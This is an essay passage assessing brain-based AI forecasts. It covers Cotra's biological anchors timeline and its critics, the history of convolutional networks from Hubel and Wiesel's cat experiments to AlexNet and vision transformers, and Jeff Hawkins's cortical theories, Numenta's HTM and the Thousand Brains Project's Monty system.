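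Alexander mostly blames the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress, and thinks that correcting it alone would have made the forecast nearly right. In the GPT-3 example, that correction cuts the wait from 26 years to 13. But correcting only the growth in training compute cuts it to 15, so the two errors were about equally serious. He rightly credits Cotra with coming close on spending and prices, but she didn't account for companies also letting training runs go on for longer.

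Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers had been working directly on that image benchmark, whereas nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed for transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Later work found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching a 2012 network was easy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress for language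 models, all between about 3x and 4x a year.

Cotra also assumed a limit on how much better algorithms could reduce the requirement in total by the end of the century. The limit was a factor of 100 for the two anchors that required the least computation, and 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors. At 3x a year, the gain between mid-2020 and December 2026 was already a factor of about 1,300.

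Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Critics raised this well before the outcome was clear. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from early 2022, points out that she had put most of her effort into the distribution of compute requirements, which spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was too confident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for price and algorithmic trends.

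In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an updated model in which AI speeds up its own development. The model forecast the arrival of AGI, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute requirement, but he divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Including AI's effect on its own development brought the median forward ten years, from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch's better figures for ordinary growth trends into Davidson's model, which brought the date forward another thirteen years, to 2030.

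### Whether the comparison with brains makes sense

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, thought better inputs could not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. He compared the method to predicting that AGI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, a prediction nobody would make.

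Compute is a better measure than watts, because artificial networks improve fairly predictably as their training compute grows. But that relationship holds among artificial networks, and it doesn't provide a way to convert between a network's FLOP and a brain's, which the anchors need. Cotra based her conversion partly on her adviser Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She thought training was more like manufacturing. The argument is ingenious, but it is weak support for a factor of 1,000.

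Yudkowsky also used anchors to some extent. According to Alexander's 2022 review, he thought that Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training, and that the right comparison for training lay somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. In Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner because he thought people would find new methods long before 2050, not because of an anchor. He rarely gave dates, though he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

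Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would develop transformative AI. He had already argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, that the method was useful for setting limits on when such AI would arrive. This works best with the most expensive estimate. If repeating all of evolution's computation would be enough to produce transformative AI, and somebody will be able to afford that this century, then transformative AI is likely this century even if the actual route is much cheaper.

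The upper limit is less secure than it looks. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems, but anybody who repeated evolution on a computer would have to simulate an environment too. The lower limit depends heavily on Cotra's argument that if transformative AI were cheap to build, somebody would already have built it, which is a claim about markets. Not everybody used the report the way Karnofsky read it, either. In a survey by Sam Clarke and Teddy McCaffary, it was the second most common source that people deferred to for their timelines, and people who defer to a forecast usually want a date.

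Alexander accepts that the headline date was wrong and that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner. But he argues that Yudkowsky had predicted a change of paradigm too deep to count as algorithmic progress, and that no such change had happened by early 2026. He also points out that the anchors roughly cancel out, since removing all of them except the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He can't decide whether this was good design or luck.

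Critics of this half-defense say that averaging helps when there are several noisy measurements of the same thing, but the anchors are rival hypotheses about how training works, and most of them must be false. They object especially to the nematodes, arguing that if a method takes the computation of individual worms seriously, even its sensible-looking estimates deserve suspicion. This goes too far, because it is reasonable to spread probability over rival hypotheses. But the resulting forecast is only as reliable as the weights, and Cotra based hers on intuition.

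Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, has recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each number to one he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. Admirers can say the model gave a good answer once someone put good numbers in, while skeptics can say that if it gives either 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, its output mostly reflects what the user already believes. Kokotajlo says, though, that playing with the model changed his mind.

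The critics' best evidence of a new paradigm is the compute that models use while answering. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before replying, which improved them a great deal without a proportionate increase in training compute. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Bio Anchors counts only training compute, so it did not account for this kind of improvement. Defenders reply that it was a one-time gain, worth perhaps two years, because a model that thinks for long enough costs more than hiring a person. Alexander agrees that it changed the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, but he thinks the effect was small compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

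It's hard to see how they could settle this, because "algorithmic progress" can include almost anything that gets more ability out of the same training run. With a definition that broad, a new idea can't refute the model, but the yearly factor then has to account for every new idea anyone has, and that was the number Cotra had studied least. Yudkowsky was right that unforeseen methods would matter, though so far they appear to have sped up the existing trend more than broken with it.

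### Cannell's forecast and the role of biology

Jacob Cannell drew a very different conclusion from much the same evidence. In *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* (2022), he argued that the abilities of both animals and artificial networks depend mainly on the total computation that goes into training them. He put this at about 10²⁵ operations over a lifetime for a human brain. AI developers were about to reach that level, and he gave about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

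Cotra's figure for the same quantity was 10²⁴, so the two of them hardly disagreed about the brain. They disagreed about whether one lifetime was the right thing to count. Cannell believed that people learn most of what they know after birth, with a general method that engineers could match. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, then gave the whole anchor a weight of 5%. The middle of her combined distribution was near 10³⁴ FLOP, nine factors of ten above Cannell's figure. At her growth rate, that difference alone is worth about 24 years. (The targets also differed, since AI could match people at most intellectual work some time before it transformed the economy.)

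Neither estimate closely matches what has happened. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Cannell's lifetime figure, but GPT-4 was not AGI. Either his threshold was too low or artificial networks were still learning less efficiently than brains. More than three years later, people are at least arguing about whether the best systems qualify as AGI, so his date may prove more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

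If effective compute grows from GPT-3's level at Epoch's rates, it passes Cotra's lifetime anchor in late 2024 and reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP by December 2026. It would then pass the short-horizon anchor in the second half of 2027 and the medium-horizon anchor in early 2031. This calculation is rough because it assumes that efficiency gains measured on ordinary language models carry over to transformative AI. But if AI transforms the economy in the next year or two, the genome anchor and all the larger ones, which together had 65% of the weight, will have been too high.

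Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for useful feedback in training, while METR measures how long a task the finished model can handle. Alexander seems to confuse the two when he thinks the evidence already rules out the short-horizon anchor because METR's tests show AI managing tasks that take people hours and we still don't have AGI. Cotra discussed the possibility that a model could learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with feedback every second or so, and then need very little extra training for longer work. Language models learned much of what they know this way. They can now do a day's programming, which is some evidence for short horizons, although developers have since added a good deal of training on longer tasks.

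Epoch AI built a model that comes close to showing what the forecast would have looked like without any biology. It estimates the compute requirement from trends in how language models improve with scale. With its default inputs, the median is 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. That is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, but Epoch also had more recent figures for the growth rates, so the biology doesn't account for the whole difference. The forecast also depended heavily on algorithmic progress. Without any, according to Epoch's *Projecting compute trends*, training compute would not pass even the lowest of Cotra's six anchors until about August 2030, and would have passed only three by 2050.

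The growth rate of effective compute also determines how much a mistake about the brain matters. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by 2.6 years at Cotra's rate of 2.4x a year, but by only about one year at Epoch's rate of 10.7x. In the neural network anchors, an error about the brain's speed is nearly squared, because a bigger model also needs more data. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, which becomes a factor of nearly 100 million in training compute. That makes the date uncertain by about 21 years at Cotra's rate and 8 at Epoch's. The biology was never precise enough to support a date, though fast growth has made this matter less.

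### Verdicts

Cotra gave transformative AI even odds of arriving by 2052 and a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. This forecast is *unresolved* because both dates are still ahead, but 2052 looks much too late. The assumed growth in effective compute *failed*, but Cotra based it on prices, spending and software benchmarks, so its failure is little evidence about reasoning from brains.

Her estimates of the compute requirement, which did come from biology, are also *unresolved*. Nobody will know which anchor was closest until somebody trains a transformative system, and perhaps not even then, because the anchors are estimates of the compute it would have taken to train one with the methods of 2020.

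Cannell's forecast is unresolved until 2032. If AGI arrives by then, the verdict should depend on whether the systems learned about as efficiently as a brain does over a lifetime, as he expected, or used thousands of times more computation.

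## The visual cortex and convolutional networks

Unlike Moravec and Cotra, who took numbers from the brain, the designers of convolutional networks took part of its layout. For most of the 2010s, their networks were the standard way for computers to recognize images. This is probably the best case for copying a brain design. *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues, 2021) credits neuroscience and faster computers with a new generation of networks "inspired by the architecture of the brain", and convolutional networks are one of its main examples.

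### Simple and complex cells

In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were trying to find out what excites cells in a cat's visual cortex, the part of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes. Spots of light, which work well on cells nearer the eye, were having little effect. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had spent several hours on one cell when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a faint moving line on the retina, and the cell was responding to lines at that angle, not to the dot.

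*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) describes 303 cortical cells in 40 anesthetized cats. Hubel and Wiesel looked for each cell's receptive field, the area of the cat's view in which light changes how often the cell fires. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field consists of side-by-side strips. Light on one strip excites the cell and light on the next suppresses it, so the cell responds best to a bar or edge that lines up with the strips. Tilting the bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

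The other 70 cells, called "complex" cells, also preferred a particular angle, but the bar could lie almost anywhere in the receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. A bar at any of those positions would then excite at least one of the simple cells, which would excite the complex cell.

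They called this wiring tentative, but speculated that a cell further along could combine signals from many complex cells and respond to a whole shape, wherever in view it appeared. The brain would then not need a separate detector for every shape in every position.

### The neocognitron

Machines that read print in the 1970s had this same problem with position. Most had to center each character before they could recognize it, which is difficult when the image is noisy or distorted. Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the Japanese broadcaster NHK's laboratories, thought the visual cortex suggested a way to avoid this problem.

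*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that alternates two kinds of layers. The first kind is made of S-cells, which are modeled on simple cells. Each S-cell responds to one feature in a small patch of the image. The second kind is made of C-cells, which are modeled on complex cells. Each C-cell takes input from a neighborhood of S-cells that all detect the same feature, and responds if any of them responds strongly. The network has three of these pairs in sequence. With each pair, the units cover more of the image and combine simpler features into more complicated ones, until a single unit at the end covers the whole image.

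Hubel and Wiesel had evidence only for the early stages, so Fukushima was guessing that the brain repeats the pattern. Recordings in monkeys gave him some support, since cells much further along responded to things like the silhouette of a monkey's hand. He knew that physiologists had found connections that did not fit the scheme, but argued that it could still describe the main flow of signals.

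The neocognitron learned without labels. When a pattern appeared, the S-cell that responded most strongly in its neighborhood strengthened its connections to the inputs that had excited it. All the other S-cells for the same feature then changed in the same way. Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, on a grid of 16 by 16 points. By the end, a different output cell responded to each digit, even when he moved the digit or distorted it a little. The network could learn all ten digits only if he adjusted its settings carefully, probably because it had room for just 24 features per layer, the most his computer's memory allowed.

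Fukushima finished with a forecast. Engineers could "extremely improve" pattern recognizers by using his method, he wrote, and it might work for speech too.

### Convolution and weight sharing

The copying step in the neocognitron's learning is an early form of weight sharing, in which many units use the same weights at different places in the image. Sliding one small set of weights across an image is called convolution, and the set is called a filter.

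Take a row of nine pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

0 0 0 9 9 9 9 9 9

A filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. Sliding it along the row gives eight results:

0 0 9 0 0 0 0 0

The 9 marks the edge. The next step, pooling, does the job of the complex cells. Group the results in pairs and keep the larger number in each:

0 9 0 0

If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the filter gives 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 0, but pooling again gives 0 9 0 0, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before. A bigger shift would change the pooled row, which is one reason to repeat filtering and pooling several times.

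Weight sharing also leaves far fewer weights to learn. If each of the eight units had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would have 8 × 9 = 72 weights. Letting each unit see only two neighboring pixels reduces this to 16, and making all the units use the same two weights reduces it to 2.

### Training with labels

At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun and his coworkers kept the alternating layers but changed how the network learned. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), they used backpropagation to train it on 9,840 labeled digits, most from zip codes on mail that had passed through Buffalo, New York. They thought supervised learning suited the task better than Fukushima's unsupervised learning. With labels, a network can learn the features that distinguish a 4 from a 9, whereas the neocognitron learned whatever features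 recurred.

The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. In its first layer, the units in each group of 576 shared the same 26 weights. The network got 3.4% of the test digits wrong, which appeared to be about as good as any system at the time.

A larger version, LeNet-5, had 345,308 connections and 60,000 weights. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported that a system built around it was reading millions of checks a month. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) reported that by the late 1990s AT&T's check-reading system, which several banks used, handled more than 10% of all checks in the United States. Fukushima's forecast had come true commercially, though on a small scale, long before most people had heard of these networks.

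### Which parts came from the brain

The clearest borrowing from the visual cortex is the alternation of feature detection and pooling in convolutional networks. LeCun's 1998 paper traces this alternation to simple and complex cells by way of the neocognitron, and his 2010 paper calls the whole family of networks "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures". The idea of a long hierarchy also came from physiology, although Fukushima had to extend it well beyond the evidence.

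Local receptive fields are a less certain case. Hubel and Wiesel found them in the cortex, but LeCun and colleagues point out that perceptrons had them in the early 1960s, at almost the same time. Engineers might well have thought of them without the biology, since neighboring pixels are obviously more closely related than distant ones.

Weight sharing did not come from the brain. Le Cun and colleagues credited it to a 1986 paper on backpropagation and justified it on the grounds that a feature useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in another. It does simplify a real pattern in the cortex, which repeats the same general kinds of detectors for each small region of the view. But Hubel and Wiesel reported that receptive fields are smaller near the center of gaze, so the cells there can't be exact copies of cells elsewhere. Fukushima also admitted that nobody knew whether real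 synapses changed in step with one another, or what mechanism could make them do it.

Weight sharing and training on thousands of labeled examples both came from outside biology, and together they contributed a great deal to the success of convolutional networks. No animal learns to see from thousands of labeled examples, though whether brains could use anything like backpropagation is a separate dispute. Without weight sharing, the 1989 network would have had nearly 40 times as many weights to learn from the same few thousand digits.

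### HMAX

If convolutional networks succeeded because they resembled the visual cortex, a model that resembled it more closely should have done at least as well. The obvious candidate was HMAX, a family of models from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT.

HMAX also alternates two kinds of layers, and *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* describes what they do in a version for recognizing faces. The first layer detects edges at a particular angle, size and position, like simple cells, and the second allows some variation in position and size. The third compares parts of the image with 1,000 stored fragments of faces. The fourth produces one number for each fragment, recording how well it matches anywhere in the image. A separate program can use these numbers to decide what the image shows.

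The important difference between HMAX and convolutional networks was in how they learned. HMAX's designers fixed its edge filters in advance to imitate real cells, and the model stored fragments chosen more or less at random. Labels affected only the classifier at the end, so more labeled pictures would not make the features any better for telling a wolf from a husky.

This was not much of a handicap while labeled pictures were scarce. In 2010, LeCun and colleagues tested several networks on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, with 30 training pictures per category. Their best design got 65.5% right with trained filters and 62.9% with random, untrained ones. A trained version with the simplest layers got only 32%. They didn't test HMAX itself, but the results suggest that on small collections the layout mattered far more than the learned features, so a model with preset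 features could compete. Such a model fell behind once there were a million pictures to learn from.

HMAX was designed mainly to explain how primates see, and researchers still use it for that. Its defeat in image recognition is weak evidence about whether it is a good theory of the brain, but it counts against the idea that imitating the brain more closely makes for better engineering.

### AlexNet

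The million pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used in a yearly contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and could make five guesses for each. In 2012 the winning entry, now known as AlexNet, missed the right answer on all five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which had five convolutional layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Most researchers in computer vision soon stopped designing features by hand.

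AlexNet had a few new tricks, including dropout and a simpler response function that made training faster, but LeCun would have recognized the layout in 1989. The big change was in scale. With shared weights, the amount of arithmetic depends on the number of connections, so the usual rule becomes 6 FLOP per connection for each example. The 1989 network went through its 9,840 digits 30 times:

6 × 98,442 × 9,840 × 30 ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

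AlexNet had about 700 million connections and went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. That took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2.5 million times as much. Graphics chips made this much computation practical. The breakthrough required no new discovery about the visual cortex, and even complete knowledge of Hubel and Wiesel's cells would not have let anyone predict that it would come in 2012 rather than 1995 or 2030.

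### Predicting the brain from the network

Fukushima had also hoped that artificial networks would help explain the brain. If engineers could build one that recognized patterns as well as people do, he wrote, it would be a powerful clue to how the brain does it.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found good evidence that he was right. They showed that convolutional networks trained to recognize objects predicted activity very well in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage in the pathway that recognizes objects. The paper introducing *STSBench*, a set of recordings from monkey visual cortex, calls their study a landmark.

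In tests like this, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network. They use some of the pictures to fit a formula that predicts a neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the activity in one of the network's layers, then check the formula on the rest. The result was surprising because the networks had learned only from pictures and labels, and nobody had designed their later layers to behave like IT.

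Later studies found that the layers also follow the same order as the visual areas. Early layers best predict V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and later ones best predict V4, an intermediate area, and then IT. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes a network in which the best layer for V4 reached a correlation of 0.95 with the recordings and a later layer reached 0.88 for IT, after correction for noise in the recordings.

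The layout that Fukushima borrowed isn't enough to explain this resemblance. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, an untrained network with random weights matched V1 and V4 at the same layer. Most of the trained networks matched V4 at a higher layer than V1, as expected, since V4 comes after V1 in the visual pathway. Training on certain tasks, such as detecting edges, didn't separate the two areas either. So at least part of the resemblance arises because the network and the monkey have to solve similar problems.

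As one might expect, networks become more like the brain as they get better at recognizing things, but only up to a point. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 models in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). As models got larger, their behavior in recognizing objects kept getting closer to that of humans, but their match to neurons leveled off.

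Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found the same leveling off in eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys and from several kinds of human brain scan. More training pictures improved the match more than extra weights did. They also trained some models partly on brain recordings. For one small model, this raised the average correlation from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its accuracy at recognizing objects from 78.3% to 76.9%. Both changes are small, but if making a model more like the brain reliably improved its vision, one would expect accuracy to rise.

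The plateau is hard to interpret. Giving the prediction formula more brain recordings improved the match most, so some of the remaining gap may come from the measurement rather than the models. A network can also predict a neuron's activity without computing it the way the brain does.

### Vision transformers

In 2020 researchers at Google built a network without most of the layout that convolutional networks share with the visual cortex. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. From the first layer on, any patch can draw information from any other, however far apart they are. After the picture is cut up, the network has no local receptive fields and no pooling between layers, and it has to learn which patches are next to each other.

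A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that objects can appear anywhere in an image. A vision transformer has to learn much of this from examples. The first vision transformers did worse than similar convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. The built-in assumptions had substituted for data, and they became less useful as data became plentiful.

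Gokce and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how well models match the brain. With little training, vision transformers did much worse than CORnet-S, a convolutional network modeled on the visual cortex, including its loops. With more training, the gap narrowed, and some vision transformers overtook CORnet-S. With enough training, then, a network with very little of the cortex's layout can predict the cortex's responses at least as well as one that copies that layout.

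Vision transformers kept weight sharing, an important part of convolutional networks, by applying the same weights to every patch. They dropped local receptive fields and pooling, which were the parts that matched what Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat visual cortex.

### Verdicts

Fukushima's forecast that his design would greatly improve pattern recognition *held up*. He expected alternating layers to cope with shifts and distortions, and their ability to do so is a large part of why convolutional networks worked. The verdict is a little generous, because he also expected the network to learn without labels, and the versions that succeeded used labels.

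The prediction that a more faithful copy of the visual cortex would recognize objects better failed, though HMAX's designers did not promise that their model would win contests.

The brain deserves a good deal of credit for the original idea. Engineers could have found local filters and weight sharing without it, and to some extent did, but they might not have alternated layers of detection and pooling as early as 1980. The brain deserves almost no credit for the timing, which depended on labeled pictures and graphics chips. The borrowed layout was most useful during the roughly 30 years when data and computing power were scarce. That is a long time for an engineering idea, and a forecaster who had backed it in 1980 would have done well. But the forecaster could not have learned from Hubel and Wiesel's findings which features of the cortex to leave out.

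## Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex and Numenta

Fukushima copied only a small part of the visual cortex. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, thought AI would need to follow the cortex much more closely. His interest in theories of the brain began with a 1979 magazine article by Francis Crick, according to Dementia Researcher. In 2004 he published his own theory in *On Intelligence*, written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, and the next year he cofounded the company Numenta to develop it.

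### The claims of *On Intelligence*

Hawkins started from an idea of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who thought the whole cortex runs one algorithm. The areas for sight, hearing and touch have similar layers and wiring, so Mountcastle reasoned that they do the same thing to different inputs. Hawkins also popularized an experiment in which ferrets with rerouted nerves processed sight in the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. If Mountcastle was right, engineers could use one procedure for vision, speech and planning instead of inventing one for each.

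Hawkins thought this procedure was prediction from memory. If someone moves your doorknob a few centimeters while you are out, you notice as soon as you reach for it, even if you have never thought about the doorknob. He inferred that the cortex constantly uses stored sequences to predict the next input from every sense. In *Understanding the brain as a memory system* (Hawkins, 2005), a talk at Princeton, he promised that a clear understanding of the brain would let people build machines "that will exceed our human ability in surprising ways".

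That promise has no date, so it is hard to score. The book's nearer-term hopes are easier to check. Montana State University's *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on the book, lists them as better speech recognition, better computer vision and smart cars. Hawkins also thought that AI researchers had, in the words of Kirkus Reviews' *On Intelligence*, "got it wrong, even with their neural networks".

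Bob Colwell, who had been chief architect of several Intel processors, was a sympathetic reader, but he complained in *Machine Intelligence Meets Neuroscience* (Colwell, 2005) that a chapter seemed to be missing between the theory of the brain and the intelligent machines.

### How hierarchical temporal memory works

Numenta tried to supply the missing step with hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a network whose cells imitate some features of real neurons that standard networks leave out. Despite the word "hierarchical" in the name, the versions Numenta tested most had only one level.

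HTM represents each input with a *sparse code*, in which only a few cells are active. A typical network has 2,048 stacks of cells, called minicolumns, with 32 cells in each, and each input activates 40 of the stacks. Two unrelated inputs share fewer than one active stack on average (40 × 40 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.8), so the network rarely confuses them, even if noise changes several of the 40.

Suppose the network has learned two sequences, A-B-C and X-B-Y:

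1. A arrives unexpectedly, and every cell in A's 40 stacks fires.
2. Signals from those cells reach certain cells in B's stacks and put them in a *predictive state*. They don't fire yet, but they are ready to fire sooner than their neighbors.
3. B arrives. In each of its stacks the primed cell fires first and suppresses the other 31.
4. These particular cells stand for "B after A", and they prime the cells for C. If X had come first, different cells in the same stacks would have fired and primed Y.

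If B arrives without A or X before it, all the cells in its stacks fire. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026) explains that this denser response activates every stored context in which B can occur, so the network predicts both C and Y. With 32 choices of cell in each of 40 stacks, B has 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible codes for different contexts.

Learning uses only local changes to connections. A primed cell strengthens its connections from the cells that were active a moment earlier if its prediction was correct, and weakens them slightly if it was wrong. If no cell predicted the input, one cell in each stack grows new connections to the cells that had just been active. This doesn't require working backwards through the network, as backpropagation does, and learning can continue for as long as the network runs.

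The network also measures surprise with an anomaly score, which is the fraction of active stacks in which it had not primed any cells. If an input activates 40 stacks and the network had primed cells in 30 of them, the score is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

### What Numenta measured and sold

HTM did best at finding anomalies in streams of data, such as readings from a server. Numenta built a benchmark for this task, on which a perfect detector scores 100 and a random one scores 11. HTM scored about 70, compared with 47 for a detector from Twitter. That is a good result, but an entry from outside Numenta scored within a point of HTM, and Numenta had designed the scoring to reward what it thought mattered, including early detection. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that several popular anomaly detection benchmarks, including Numenta's, contained mislabeled anomalies.

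Numenta also compared HTM with a long short-term memory network, the standard recurrent network of the time, at forecasting demand for New York taxis two and a half hours ahead. The two were about equally accurate, but when the researchers changed the pattern of demand partway through, HTM adapted sooner because it learned from every new reading, whereas they retrained the other network only at intervals. HTM was therefore a respectable method for small streams of numbers, but it never became competitive at recognizing photographs or producing language, the tasks that recurrent networks and then transformers became known for.

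In the early 2010s Numenta sold Grok, a program that monitored computer systems for unusual behavior, and in 2015 it licensed the product to another company. The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) quoted Hawkins describing Numenta's mission as being "a catalyst for machine intelligence". Machine intelligence advanced much faster over the next decade because of deep learning, not Numenta's work.

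By January 2025, when Numenta announced that it was moving its cortical research into a separate nonprofit, its business had shifted to making transformers run faster and more cheaply. Its product for running language models on ordinary processors is called NuPIC, a name it had previously used for its HTM software. Of its earlier ideas, sparsity carried over best, because a processor can skip any multiplication by zero.

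### The Thousand Brains theory

The nonprofit, called the Thousand Brains Project, is developing a later version of Hawkins's theory. HTM was mostly about predicting the next item in a sequence, but much of what a brain senses changes because the body moves. For example, whether a fingertip sliding across a mug meets the handle depends on where it starts and which way it moves.

In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) describe the cortex as many columns, each about 300 to 600 micrometers across and receiving signals from its own small patch of skin or retina. They propose that every column also receives information about how its patch is moving, and uses it to track the patch's location in a *reference frame*, a set of coordinates attached to the object being sensed. One layer of the column represents the location, another represents what the patch senses there,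 and a third represents the whole object. As its patch moves over a mug, a single column can learn a complete model of the mug while sensing only a small part at a time.

Many columns therefore have their own models of the same mug. Each produces guesses about what the person is touching or seeing, and long-range connections between the columns reconcile these guesses, a process Hawkins calls voting. This is why a person can recognize a mug with one grasp of the whole hand but needs several movements with one finger.

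In Hawkins's theory, even the first visual area learns whole objects, and the hierarchy records how objects fit together, as with a logo on a cup. This is very different from the scheme that Fukushima borrowed, in which early areas detect edges and only the last stages recognize whole objects.

### What the Thousand Brains Project built

The project's software is named Monty, after Mountcastle. Its learning modules play the role of columns. Each one considers many hypotheses of the form "this is a mug, tilted this way, and the sensor is on the rim". When the sensor moves, the module works out where it should now be on each candidate object:

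new location = old location + movement, rotated to match the object's supposed orientation

The hypothesis gains evidence if the stored model has a matching surface at that location and loses evidence if the surface doesn't fit. Modules vote in a similar way. If one module's sensor seems to be on the mug's rim, that module can calculate where a second module's sensor must be on the same mug, and the second module gives extra weight to any hypothesis that matches that position.

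In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects after showing it each one in 14 orientations.

| Test condition | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% |
| Noise, new orientations, and every surface turned the same blue | 73.1% |

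Adding modules that voted reduced the number of movements Monty needed, without much change in accuracy.

After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch on the same views. A vision transformer pretrained on 14 million pictures named objects about as well as Monty, but its training took 528 million times as many FLOP. When the systems learned objects one at a time, the transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, while Monty mostly retained them.

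These advantages are real, but the comparison favors Monty in some ways. Nearly all of the transformer's FLOP went into its earlier training, which engineers do only once for many tasks. Teaching a standard network one object at a time, without mixing in old examples, is also about the hardest test of its memory. Monty's designers built in a good deal of geometry that the transformer had to learn. The tests used isolated objects in a simulator, and the computation Monty needs to recognize an object currently grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned.

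It is also unclear how much the results depend on ideas about the cortex. Monty doesn't use HTM's cells, predictive states or minicolumns. It stores points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates and scores hypotheses with a method Leadholm and colleagues compare to the particle filters that robots use to find their position on a map. They call robotics the closest prior research and say their results do not focus on biological realism in the implementation. The idea for Monty came from Hawkins's theory, but the system has produced the best results while leaving out most of the details of the cortex studied over two decades of work.

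The journal *Neural Computation* published both the Monty results and the revised theory in 2026. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a quarterly review, reports 197 code contributions in three months and progress on modeling objects made of other objects. Monty so far deals with stationary objects. Goria, an outside researcher, extended it to moving ones and tested it on four boxes that look identical but have different hidden weights. After three throws, it identified the right box 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. To Goria's knowledge, nobody had yet implemented the project's own proposal for modeling how objects behave.

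### Prediction without the cortex

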